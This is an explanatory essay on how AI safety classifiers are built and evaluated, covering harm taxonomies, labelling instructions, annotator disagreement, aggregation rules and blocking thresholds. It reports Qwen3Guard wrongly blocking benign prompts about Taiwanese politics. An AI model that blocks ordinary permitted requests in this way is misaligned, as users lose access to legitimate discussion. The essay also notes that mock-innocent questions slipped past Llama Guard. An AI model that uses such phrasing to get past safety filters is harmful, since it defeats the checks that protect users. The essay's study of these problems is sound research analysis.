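Qwen3Guard's published definition of "Politically Sensitive Topics" doesn't seem to cover this prompt. Despite its broad name, the category is limited to deliberately creating or spreading "demonstrably untrue" information that risks deceiving the public or harming society. An open request for neutral analysis fits that definition poorly, even though the invented presidential statement could count as false information about a public figure. Chu and colleagues describe many of the other prompts as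 general discussion of public figures or related topics.

The comparison warrants caution. The researchers, who work for the Taiwanese telecommunications company Chunghwa Telecom, chose the labels and tested their own model on prompts from the same pool as its training data, which gave their model a large advantage. Their labelling rules also favoured leaving sensitive or controversial topics to the chatbot instead of blocking them. They used Llama Guard's categories, which cover politics only as false information about elections, so an ordinary political question was very unlikely to be labelled "unsafe".

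A provider whose policy banned discussion of Taiwan's foreign relations could say the 18 blocks were correct under its own rules. The Qwen Team can't easily say this, because its published policy contains no such ban. Two guard models that Chu and colleagues didn't build, ShieldGemma and one from NVIDIA, also wrongly blocked fewer than 1% of the safe prompts. This makes it less likely that the test favoured TWGuard, although ShieldGemma may just be more permissive in general.

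The cause is harder to establish. Strict mode, which also blocks "controversial" texts, roughly tripled Qwen3Guard's rate of wrong blocks, so about two thirds of the 21 were probably labeled only "controversial". Chu and colleagues suggest that the model is broadly sensitive to politics, but they don't report which category it gave for each prompt. The model may have learned this sensitivity from its training examples, many of which the Qwen Team generated from keywords chosen for each category. A list of political keywords could teach a model to react to a president's name, though the team tried to prevent that kind of mistake by pairing unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones. Chinese restrictions on political speech are another plausible cause, but the study can't show that they contributed.

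Even a classifier with the right category can miss unsafe prompts. Llama Guard 3, which has a hate category, missed 58 of the 133 unsafe prompts in the same test. About 69% of the missed prompts used a mock-innocent question format common on Taiwanese forums. One was a question about how many years it would take gay people to die out now that they could marry.

### Taking the list from laws and rulebooks

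*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the "ad hoc safety taxonomies" that organisations devise separately, because these often have little connection to the rules that businesses must follow. The team instead built its categories from more than 150 documents, including the EU's AI Act, professional rules for American lawyers, platform guidelines and corporate codes of conduct. A software agent collected the documents, and GPT-4o helped to extract over 1,000 rules and group them into more than 400 risk categories. The team then used language models to write over 100,000 safe and unsafe examples.

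They tested 19 guard models and moderation services on the result. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an F1 score of 38.7 out of 100 on messaging platforms but only 1.9 on finance and 2.8 on law. One of IBM's Granite Guardian models scored 90.4 on finance and 80.2 on law.

Google never gave ShieldGemma a category for insider trading or forged court filings, so its low score mostly reflects a different list of categories rather than poor performance. The result is still useful to a bank considering ShieldGemma. A classifier can also score low when it has a category with a matching name. Llama Guard 4 has a privacy category but scored only 6.0 on examples based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, perhaps because that law regulates much more than leaking someone's address.

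Laws have an advantage over a list that a company's policy team writes in private, because people in a democracy can find out who passed a law, challenge it in court and vote for someone who will change it. But much of POLY-GUARD's material comes from private companies. Rules from Instagram or Amazon contain those companies' value judgments, and collecting them in one dataset doesn't make them more legitimate. Kang and colleagues also had to choose which documents to include, and how GPT-4o grouped the rules affected the boundaries between categories.

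Borrowing a taxonomy can have similar problems. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the report on another guard model from Alibaba, says its team adopted a published taxonomy called S-Eval because writing a new standard "could introduce its own biases and inconsistencies". The resulting 28 categories cover incitement to "illegal assemblies", promotion of "extreme selfishness" and encouraging minors to play truant. Governments differ on which assemblies are illegal, and people disagree about what counts as extreme selfishness. The team may have avoided adding its own biases, but it accepted those already in S-Eval.

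When the team relabelled examples from other public datasets under the new taxonomy, some changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. The team removed some of these, about 10% of the data, to make the training examples more consistent. Some of the changes may have corrected mistakes, but the report attributes the inconsistency to the datasets' different standards.

### One standard for everyone

The strongest practical argument for a shared industry list is that buyers could compare classifiers on the same categories. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4 leaves out competitors' results because competitors' models typically follow different policies. A public standard with numbered versions also gives critics one document to examine, instead of dozens of company policies that may change without notice.

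MLCommons comes closer to this than any of the companies in the table. Its working group was open to anyone and made decisions, such as which hazards to include, by consensus. But most members were researchers and engineers, and several worked for companies that make classifiers, including Meta, Google and NVIDIA. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a global team wrote the guidelines in American English, following US cultural norms, and that there was no public comment period. The group's consensus doesn't show that the billions of people whose messages a classifier might check would agree.

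A standard can also spread a judgment that is later removed from it. The original MLCommons list included prostitution among sex-related crimes, although it is legal in several countries. Version 1.0 no longer mentions prostitution, but the Llama Guard 4 card still does, so a developer who relies on that card is using a rule the standard no longer contains.

With a shared list, fewer groups make these value judgments, but the list contains just as many of them. This matters much more for hate, professional advice and politics than for nerve gas or child sexual abuse, where nearly everyone wants the same rule. Chu and colleagues point out that a prompt about same-sex marriage might deserve different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, even though people in both places speak Mandarin. MLCommons is researching versions for other languages and cultures, according to its *ailuminate multimodal*, but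 version 1.0 applies the same policy everywhere.

A better standard would have a short list of compulsory categories and let communities set more of the others. MLCommons' contextual hazards are a start, though there are only two. Local control is risky because a government could use it to add "illegal assemblies" to the list. But differences between lists help outsiders notice questionable rules. Qwen3Guard's reaction to prompts about Taiwanese politics stood out partly because other guard models let the same prompts through.

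## How do labelling instructions shape the answers counted as correct?

Two teams can use the same harm categories and still produce different labels, because annotators work from instructions as well as category names. Labelling guidelines usually define each category, give some examples and include one or more questions with fixed answers. They can be one sentence long or run to 300 pages, as did the Facebook moderation guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021. The annotators' answers then become the reference labels, whatever the questions were.

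### Same definitions, different forms

Even the layout of the labelling form can affect which labels annotators choose. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, paid 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. Annotators chose "hate speech" 26.8% of the time when both options appeared on one screen, and 33.5% of the time when they labelled all their tweets for hate speech before labelling any for offensive language. Someone who dislikes a tweet but is asked only about hate speech may choose that label to express the dislike.

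The researchers then trained a set of classifiers on the labels from each layout. For hate speech, average accuracy was almost the same for all five layouts, between 0.68 and 0.70 on a measure that gives hateful and other tweets equal weight. But the classifiers didn't always flag the same tweets. Some of this disagreement would occur with any two sets of annotators, but a buyer comparing accuracy figures couldn't tell that the layouts differed. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single screen is the most common layout because it needs the fewest clicks. It also produced the fewest hate labels, so a team that picks it to save money may get a more permissive classifier without meaning to.

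### The annotator's opinion or the company's rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. Instructions for descriptive labelling invite annotators to give their own views, as in a survey, while those for prescriptive labelling tell them to put those views aside and apply one policy.

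To show the difference, they gave 200 tweets to 60 crowd workers in Britain, in three groups of 20. They chose tweets on which earlier annotators had split two to one, so low agreement was likely from the start. In the table, kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
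| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Disregard what other people might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Disregard your own feelings and follow detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | The same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Members of the control group were given a short definition (abuse aimed at a protected group or its members) and a question about "criteria", but they agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal opinions did. A short definition can therefore make a dataset look as if it applies a rule when the annotators are mostly using their own rules.

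High agreement doesn't make a policy good, since 20 people can apply a bad rule consistently. But a company that wants to enforce its own policy needs prescriptive instructions, as *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also advises. Röttger and colleagues add that written guidelines make the chosen view visible, so that people can challenge it. Outsiders can do this only if they can read the guidelines.

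### Datasets that don't say which they used

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and judged that only five closely followed one of the two approaches. Two fitted neither. Annotators for one of these had 11 detailed criteria, but one criterion was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, and each annotator had to decide what was problematic. The other dataset, published in 2017, supplied the tweets for both experiments above. Its annotators had a brief definition and had to judge the writer's intent.

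Suppose two of three annotators mark a post quoting a shift manager's slur as hateful. In a descriptive dataset, which records annotators' own judgments, the third answer shows that some people see the post differently. In a prescriptive dataset, which asks annotators to apply set guidelines, the disagreement needs investigating, because either someone misread the guidelines or the guidelines don't cover quoted slurs. If the dataset's makers don't say which approach they took, its users can't tell whether to preserve the disagreement or correct it. Many users take the majority vote, which treats the third annotator as mistaken.

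A platform that trains a classifier on such labels ends up enforcing a mixture of a short definition and a few crowd workers' own judgments. Nobody wrote this combined rule down, so nobody can look it up or propose changes to it.

### What a post contains and whether it breaks the rule

Even a team with a clear policy has to choose whether to ask annotators if a comment breaks the rule, or to ask if it contains the things the rule forbids and let software work out the verdict. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the two questions produce different verdicts, although logically they should produce the same ones.

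The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for forum comments. Each code banned three features, and any one of them was enough for a violation. The forum guidelines, for instance, banned threats, obscene language and negative remarks about characteristics such as race or religion. For each code, the team collected 2,000 images or comments and had 20 people judge each item in each condition.

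In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. If they said yes to any, the researchers recorded a violation. In the other condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes, by an average of 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs but under 8 for clothing and forum comments. Judgments differed significantly for 37.8% of individual meals and only 3.5% of individual comments. The comments are the closest case to what safety classifiers do, but a test at the usual 5% level can flag 3.5% of items by chance, so the evidence about comments comes from the average across all 2,000.

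The team then trained models on both sets of labels and tested them against people's direct judgments about the rule. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more violations under all four codes. Switching to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. For comments, the accuracy gap was noisier and may not be statistically significant for every model.

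Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are judging a violation. A mistaken verdict may harm someone, whereas a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. If they are right, the annotators, without being told to, demanded more evidence when a mistake would be worse, as Rudner said scientists must.

Other explanations do less well. Telling the factual group what the judgments were for, such as whether clothes suited an office or school, didn't close the gap. Whether people gave their verdict before or after considering the features also made little difference. Asking three questions may contribute to the gap, because it gives people three chances to say yes. If someone says yes to each of three doubtful features 10% of the time, independently, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. But that wouldn't explain why people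 also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often when they had the rule in front of them.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or rebuttal. The participants were North American crowd workers, and the researchers picked items in which at least one banned feature was arguably present. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size on a real platform is unknown. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that developers routinely train on factual labels, and name Perspective as an example, but companies disclose too little about their labelling for anyone to prove it.

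The study treats direct judgments as correct because the aim is to automate human judgment, but it leaves open whether people judge better when they settle the facts first. Giving a writer the benefit of the doubt leaves more borderline abuse online. Choosing whether to ask labellers for a judgment or for the facts therefore partly decides who loses out in doubtful cases, although a data team may see it as a question of form design.

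The paper's terms can be confusing because it calls its factual condition "descriptive" and includes both of Röttger's approaches in it. It does so because asking whether a post meets the criteria for hate speech is still asking what the post is. The distinction is less clear when the criteria are a platform's own rules, but annotators may still answer more freely if they don't know that answering yes will get the post removed.

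### Working out the rules annotators follow

No guidelines cover every case, so annotators fill the gaps with their own rules. Asking annotators for these rules takes time, and people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Apple, instead infers the rules from the labels.

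The researchers used GPT-4o to extract safety-related words and phrases from a public dataset, then condensed these into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software marks which concepts appear in each text. For each annotator, the researchers fit a small model that labels a text safe unless it contains certain concepts or combinations of them. This "annotator policy model" is a short, readable list of weights or if-then rules. As a check, they had GPT-4o label texts once as "Alice", who considers weapons content safe, and once as "Bob", who considers drugs content safe. As expected, Alice's policy model relied on drug concepts and Bob's on weapon concepts.

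The study's headline accuracy in predicting language models' labels is over 80%, but the detailed results range from 71% to 83%. The policy models are useful as rough descriptions, but on one of the two datasets the if-then rules caught only about half to three fifths of the texts that each language model had marked unsafe.

The researchers then turned to 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated, and looked for three sources of disagreement:

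- **Task errors.** Annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Clearer instructions or training should help.
- **Ambiguous policy.** Some annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful remark. The experts who set the reference labels considered this safe, but the policy didn't clearly settle it.
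- **Differing values.** One user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot chatted warmly about nature before asking about Mount Everest. Annotators disagreed, partly along lines of age, about whether this was an acceptable reply to a falsehood.

Oesterling and colleagues stress that ambiguity and differing values are often hard to separate, because clarifying a rule can mean making a value choice. For example, a ban on "offensive language" may not say whether people can quote such language for educational purposes. Allowing quotation favours people like the worker reporting the manager's slur, while banning it favours readers who don't want to see the word. Either change could go into the next version of the guidelines as a clarification. OpenAI's team, which met regularly to make its guidelines more precise, was probably making policy too.

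The method shows what annotators disagree about, but the researchers still have to work out why. It also depends on the concepts being plain facts about the text, and some aren't. One rule includes "manipulative or coordinated misinformation", which already takes considerable judgment to identify.

### Reasons with no box to tick

A label can also hide what the annotator objected to. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, analysed 5,372 comments by people rating the safety of AI-generated images. Between them, the 637 annotators saw 1,000 images, each with the prompt that produced it. Annotators were asked to "actively refer to your unique values and your personal experiences", but the form then offered a fixed list of reasons: violence, sexual content, stereotypes or hate, and "other".

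Many comments didn't fit the list. Annotators found distorted faces disturbing, and one took the distortion as a sign of pain, though the instructions didn't mention image quality. Others judged the prompt as well as the picture, though the task was to judge only the picture. For an image of a sleeping man covered in red paint, annotators chose "violent" 28 times and "not harmful" four times. One commented that some people might see violence but that the description said it was paint. The label "violent" doesn't show whether an annotator saw blood or expected other people to see it.

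The form asked annotators how harmful they found each image and, separately, how harmful they thought other people would find it. About 79% of annotators gave higher average scores on the second question. A company that asked only one of these questions would get noticeably different reference labels depending on which it chose, and could truthfully say either way that people had rated the images for harm.

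Wang and colleagues also conclude that the task's structure influenced what people flagged and how they justified it. This is plausible, since the experiment with five layouts shows that forms can have such effects. But Wang and colleagues used only one set of instructions, so they had nothing to compare it with. The comments also overrepresent annotators who were inclined to write them, since a third of the participants left none.

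### When a language model writes the labels

Language models now write many of the labels, including most of those behind Qwen3Guard. Models don't get tired or skip the guidelines to finish sooner, so the form might matter less. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested this on the 3,000 tweets the 917 Americans had labelled. They gave seven models the same definitions in 12 task designs. The designs differed in whether the models labelled hate and offence together, whether they received tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether they had to give a confidence score.

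When the researchers repeated a design with the same model, the labels barely changed (median kappa 0.91). Agreement fell to 0.76 between designs, and to 0.54 between the models and the human majority. Across all combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. The choice of model mattered most. GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 39.8%, so a team that swapped one for the other would roughly halve or double the share of its training data labelled as hate speech.

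Design changes affected the models' results about twice as much as layout changes had affected people's, although the two sets of changes weren't the same. Newer models may vary less, but a team that runs its labelling twice and gets the same answers could easily mistake consistency for correctness. Confidence scores don't solve this problem, because they were a better guide to whether a model would repeat its label than to whether people agreed with it.

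A model's judgments also depend on how much of the policy the prompt includes. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared judgments on 57 rules and found that LLM judges tend to report fewer violations of a rule when the prompt contains the full set than when it contains that rule alone. Checking one rule at a time, which may seem more careful, therefore also tends to be stricter.

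These effects don't make the labels arbitrary. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), the wording of the prompt and the answer scale shifted models' judgments about whether someone had broken a rule. But those judgments still depended on both the rule's text and its purpose, much as people's do.

It is harder to tell who decided on a label when a model assigns it. If a person labels the workplace post as hateful, a manager can ask why and compare the answer with the guidelines. If a model does, responsibility is spread among whoever wrote the prompt, the engineer who picked the model and the company that trained it. That company's policies and annotators influenced what the model labels as hateful, perhaps years earlier and for another product. A team that labels its data with another company's model therefore adopts some of that company's value judgments.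 Borrowing the company's harm taxonomy would have a similar effect, but the team could read the list of categories first.

Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to disclose the exact questions they put to annotators. If a model writes the labels, the developer would also have to name the model and describe the task design, including the number of tweets in each prompt. In tests by Reiter and colleagues, showing six tweets at a time instead of one lowered the share labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points.

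## What happens when the people labelling disagree?

When annotators disagree about a text, the rule for merging their answers can decide which reference label it gets.

### Ten people, three labels

Suppose ten people rate the post about the shift manager's slur from 0 (acceptable) to 4 (extremely harmful). Six don't belong to the group the slur targets, and they all rate the post 0. The other four belong to the group and don't want to see the word spelled out, and they rate the post 3, 3, 3 and 4.

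| Rule | Calculation | Reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Six of ten chose 0 | 0, acceptable |
| Average | 13 ÷ 10 = 1.3 | 1, slightly harmful |
| Equal weight for each group | (0 + 3.25) ÷ 2 = 1.625 | 2, moderately harmful |

Majority voting protects the label from one careless annotator, but it ignores how strongly the minority objects. The label would still be 0 if the four had given the post a 1. Averaging counts the strength of their objection but hides the split, since ten mildly bothered people could produce the same number. Weighting the groups equally keeps a group from being outvoted just because fewer of its members signed up. But it also counts each of the four people one and a half times as much as each of the six, and the result depends on how someone chooses the groups. Dividing the same ten people by age into two groups of five would give 1.3 again, the same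 as the plain average.

If the form had offered only "harmful" and "acceptable", the majority would have chosen "acceptable" and equal weighting would have produced an exact tie. The label would then depend on a tie-breaking rule that probably nobody outside the data team has seen.

Majority voting affects smaller groups most when the same split recurs. If every post that quotes a slur goes to six people from one group and four from the other, and they split as above, the larger group decides every label despite being only 60% of the labellers. Keeping the individual labels doesn't solve this on its own. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that a model trained to make as few errors as possible will still learn to predict the largest group's opinion.

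### Beliefs, dialect and a crowd of 104

In 2019, Maarten Sap and others reported that toxicity classifiers wrongly flagged text in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans use. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) looked at how annotators' beliefs affect their labels. The team asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes.

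People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). They were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The annotator's race mattered much less. Black annotators found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white annotators did, but not significantly more racist. Because the first study used only fifteen posts, a second had another 173 people rate 571 posts. The link between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts appeared again, but several other links did not.

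Most datasets have too few labels per item to study such patterns. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of different ages, genders and ethnicities judge the same 350 chatbot conversations, in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. They removed 19 people for poor work, which left 104 sets of judgments on every conversation. Each person answered 16 questions about possible harms, and a single "yes" made that person's overall verdict "unsafe". Each verdict therefore already merged 16 answers before anyone combined the verdicts of different people.

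In-house safety experts, who also write rating guidelines, labelled the conversations too. Their labels differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts 
considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the crowd did in the other 4%. A classifier that imitated the crowd's majority perfectly would therefore be only 66% accurate when measured against the experts' labels. The experts may have spotted dangers that the crowd missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard.

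### The borderline cases

Labellers tend to disagree most about prompts that are neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful. To study this middle range, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, used a language model to write more than 60,000 prompts at 11 levels of harm, then selected 150, most of them borderline. One asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents, a question that either a nurse or a person planning to hurt themselves could send. One hundred Americans rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100 and disagreed most about those of medium to fairly high harm.

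The raters still agreed about a lot. Features of the prompts, such as a risk of harm to children, explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' own traits explained about 2%. According to the paper, the second figure was bound to be small because the prompts were chosen to vary so much.

The team also tested WildGuard, a guard model that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Treated as ratings of 0 or 100, its verdicts differed from people's ratings by 40 points on average, slightly more than random numbers did. The test was harsh because WildGuard was not built to give ratings and the prompts were chosen for their difficulty. But most of these prompts had no answer that nearly everyone would accept, and a yes-or-no verdict can't show that.

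Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the distinction between hateful and merely offensive posts. They used HateXplain, a public dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal" by three crowd workers. The workers disagreed on about half of the posts. For 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive. Many platforms treat the two differently, so one person's vote could decide whether such a post stays up.

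The researchers then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model. The first learned from the majority labels, and the second from the proportion of annotators who chose each label. The third learned to predict the labels of 106 annotators separately and averaged the predictions. All three were at least 80% accurate on posts where the annotators had agreed. On disputed posts, the first two were about 58% accurate and the third was 54.5% accurate.

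Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't repair the damage done by majority voting. Their accuracy figures don't quite show this, because the paper appears to count a prediction as correct when it matches the majority label. After a two-to-one vote, one different answer could have changed that label, so even a very good model would often miss it. The models' confidence is more informative. When the model trained on majority labels made a mistake on the border between hateful and offensive, its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the model that predicted annotators separately. Training on majority labels apparently made the model more confident about posts that people disagreed on.

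### Carelessness and misreading

Some of this disagreement certainly comes from carelessness or misreading, and a sceptic could say that much of it does and that majority voting is there to filter out such mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues removed people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, but they admit that the remaining noise is hard to separate from sincere disagreement. Some of the disagreement that Oesterling and colleagues studied also came from errors.

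But people who pay attention also disagree. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed attention checks. The remaining 100 people rated clearly harmful test prompts 92 out of 100 on average and clearly harmless ones 7, so they had understood the task. Yet in the same session, they gave widely different ratings to the borderline prompts. The ratings in the study by Sap and colleagues also varied with raters' beliefs, which random mistakes wouldn't do.

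HateXplain allows another check, because its annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, 73% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. Muhumuza and colleagues take this as evidence that the annotators had read the same content and applied different thresholds. The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because two people can highlight the same slur when only one of them has noticed that the writer is quoting it. The researchers also acknowledge that with three annotators per post they can't distinguish real differences of opinion from noise, since one person may have misread the post.

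Carelessness is a good reason to check annotators' work and collect more than one label, but not to assume that whoever was outvoted made a mistake. Asking the same people to rate the same posts again a month later would help show which disagreements are stable.

### Across cultures

A company can also miss disagreement by hiring raters who are too alike. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and where they came from. They grouped countries into cultural zones by how residents answered the World Values Survey, an international poll. They then tested whether a rater's zone helped predict ratings after accounting for demographics such as age, gender and ethnicity. It helped in six of the eight datasets, but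 explained only about 5% of the remaining differences between raters.

They then divided countries into four broad groups by whether their people lean towards traditional or secular values, and towards survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets they could test, roughly 10% of items were probably considered unsafe by exactly one group. Under a stricter cut-off, the figure fell to about 3%. Some groups had as few as three raters for an item, so both figures are rough.

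Saakyan and colleagues say that a dataset without raters from that group would wrongly label such items as safe. Calling that label wrong assumes that one group's objection is enough to make an item unsafe. One of their examples is a comment that says "Disgusting!" and asks how many decades the Roman Catholic Church will take to wise up. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries considered it harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Another is a post congratulating Uganda on fighting homosexuality. Eleven of the 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries considered it harmful, but only one of the five from secular countries that emphasise survival did.

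Under the study's rule, both posts count as unsafe. Many people would want to remove the second and keep the first, because they think gay people need protection from abuse more than a church needs protection from criticism. A more diverse group of raters would alert a platform to both disputes, but the platform would still have to decide whose objection should prevail.

### Values or demographics?

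Later research supports the finding that beliefs matter, and suggests demographics are a poor guide to them. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive social media comments were. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. People who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm rated the comments as slightly more offensive. Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which reduced the differences between regions but didn't remove them.

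In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings and describe the values behind them. These descriptions predicted the person's other ratings better than demographics did in four of five datasets, including DICES. The exception was an American opinion survey, in which political affiliation was highly predictive. Since the model inferred the values from ratings, its descriptions may partly reflect rating habits. Sap, Davani and their colleagues provide better evidence about values because they asked people about their values separately from the ratings.

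In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a model on labels from five tasks, including judgments of offensiveness and safety. Giving the model each annotator's identity improved its predictions much more than giving it their age, gender, race and education. Neither kind of information helped with annotators the model had never seen before. A chatbot company therefore can't learn much about what a new user finds harmful by asking for their age and race.

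Demographics can help predict people's judgments. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) found that they predicted people's verdicts on social behaviour better than other facts people had disclosed about themselves, although five of a person's own comments on similar cases worked better still. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the mixed results. In its three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels for the same text, but demographic information improved predictions of a group's average more clearly than predictions of one person's answer. Averaging many people's answers mostly cancels out individual differences but preserves any tendency the group shares.

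In the example with ten raters, then, the four members of the targeted group may not agree with each other. They may still deserve extra weight because they are the people the slur hurts, whether or not their group membership predicts their answers.

### Keeping the disagreement

One remedy is to train the classifier on the full distribution of labels. For the workplace post, it would learn that 60% of raters chose 0, 30% chose 3 and 10% chose 4. This represents the raters' views more accurately than a single number, but it needs many raters. With only three, the share choosing any label can only be zero, a third, two thirds or all. Li and colleagues paid 100 people $15 an hour for a session that typically took 65 minutes, which comes to about $11 per prompt. At that price, labelling 100,000 texts would cost over a million dollars.

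The distribution also depends on who the raters were, so recruiting six people from one group and four from the other still affects the result. Gordon and colleagues also point out that you can know how many people disagree without knowing who they are or why they disagree.

Another approach is to predict each annotator's answer separately. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including training one model per annotator or giving a shared model a separate output for each person. This can substantially improve predictions of an individual's answers. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1's predictions of a person's ratings were off by an average of 25 points when it was given the crowd's average ratings of 100 other prompts, but by 20 points when it was given that person's own ratings of those prompts. GPT-5, a newer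 model, was no more accurate.

Personal predictions could suit a filter that one person sets up for their own feed. But a public post has many readers, so the platform still has to combine the predictions. If it averages them, as Muhumuza and colleagues did, the largest group's view can dominate again. Personal predictions also require a company to store or infer what people think about sensitive subjects.

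Replacing the missing raters with a language model is cheaper, but not yet reliable. Saakyan and colleagues used four models to predict the verdicts of the four cultural groups in their study. On the one dataset with ratings from all four groups, the models didn't consistently beat a rule that labelled everything unsafe. They were more useful for finding posts likely to divide people, which a company could then send to a more diverse group of human raters.

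### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes the choice of whose opinions count explicit. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on 107,620 comments, each rated by five people from a pool of more than 17,000. It learned to predict how each of those people would rate a new comment. The system then works as follows:

1. Someone specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, with a certain mix of ethnicities and political views.
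2. The software picks 12 annotators who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them.
3. It repeats this with 100 different juries that fit the same description.
4. The median result becomes the verdict.

The researchers asked content moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to design juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. On average, the share of non-white people was 2.9 times as high in these juries as in the original dataset. The juries changed 13.6% of a standard classifier's verdicts, mostly on comments that the annotators had disagreed about more than usual.

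The model's errors also fit the later findings about demographics. On a scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. Using the annotator's demographic groups reduced this error to 0.81, and using the annotator's identity reduced it to 0.61. The system therefore predicts each juror's individual rating, even though users choose jurors mostly by group. This avoids treating every Black woman as having the same opinion, but two juries with the same specification can disagree.

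Someone still has to choose the jury, and the moderators who did so in this study were all under 35 and mostly white. A platform could pick jurors who would approve whatever it already wanted to do. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that choosing racist jurors would produce a racist classifier, and that companies could use a jury to avoid blame for their decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders test other juries. This would give people more to argue with than an unexplained score does, but the software only predicts how the jurors would vote, so they never see the post or discuss the case.

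A platform still has to decide whether a post stays up or comes down, and jury learning gives it a way to do so. But the team that makes the dataset doesn't have to make that decision for every platform. If it keeps the individual labels, a support forum for people who have suffered racist abuse can give more weight to members of the targeted group, while a news site can use a different jury. Either site can also send the most divisive posts to a moderator or put a warning on them.

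## Who sets the threshold, and what does it trade off?

After a platform settles on its reference labels, it still has to decide how high a post must score before the software acts. If the scores are calibrated, the platform can calculate this threshold from how bad it considers each kind of mistake. The calculation also works in reverse, so even a threshold chosen out of habit implies a view about how bad each kind of mistake is.

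### From two costs to one number

Suppose a post scores p. If the platform leaves it up, the chance of a missed harm is p. If the platform blocks it, the chance of a wrong block is 1 − p. Blocking makes sense when leaving the post up has the higher expected cost:

p × (cost of a missed harm) > (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong block)

Solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = cost of a wrong block ÷ (cost of a wrong block + cost of a missed harm)

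If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. If a wrong block is four times as bad as a missed harm, the threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. This is a numerical example of inductive risk. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so nobody has to put an absolute value on either.

A default of 0.5, like the one in Mozilla.ai's library, treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The post about the shift manager's slur scored 0.6 in the earlier example. Blocking it makes sense only if you think leaving up a hateful post is more than two thirds as bad as silencing someone reporting abuse. Outsiders can't make this calculation for OpenAI's flag, because OpenAI doesn't publish the threshold.

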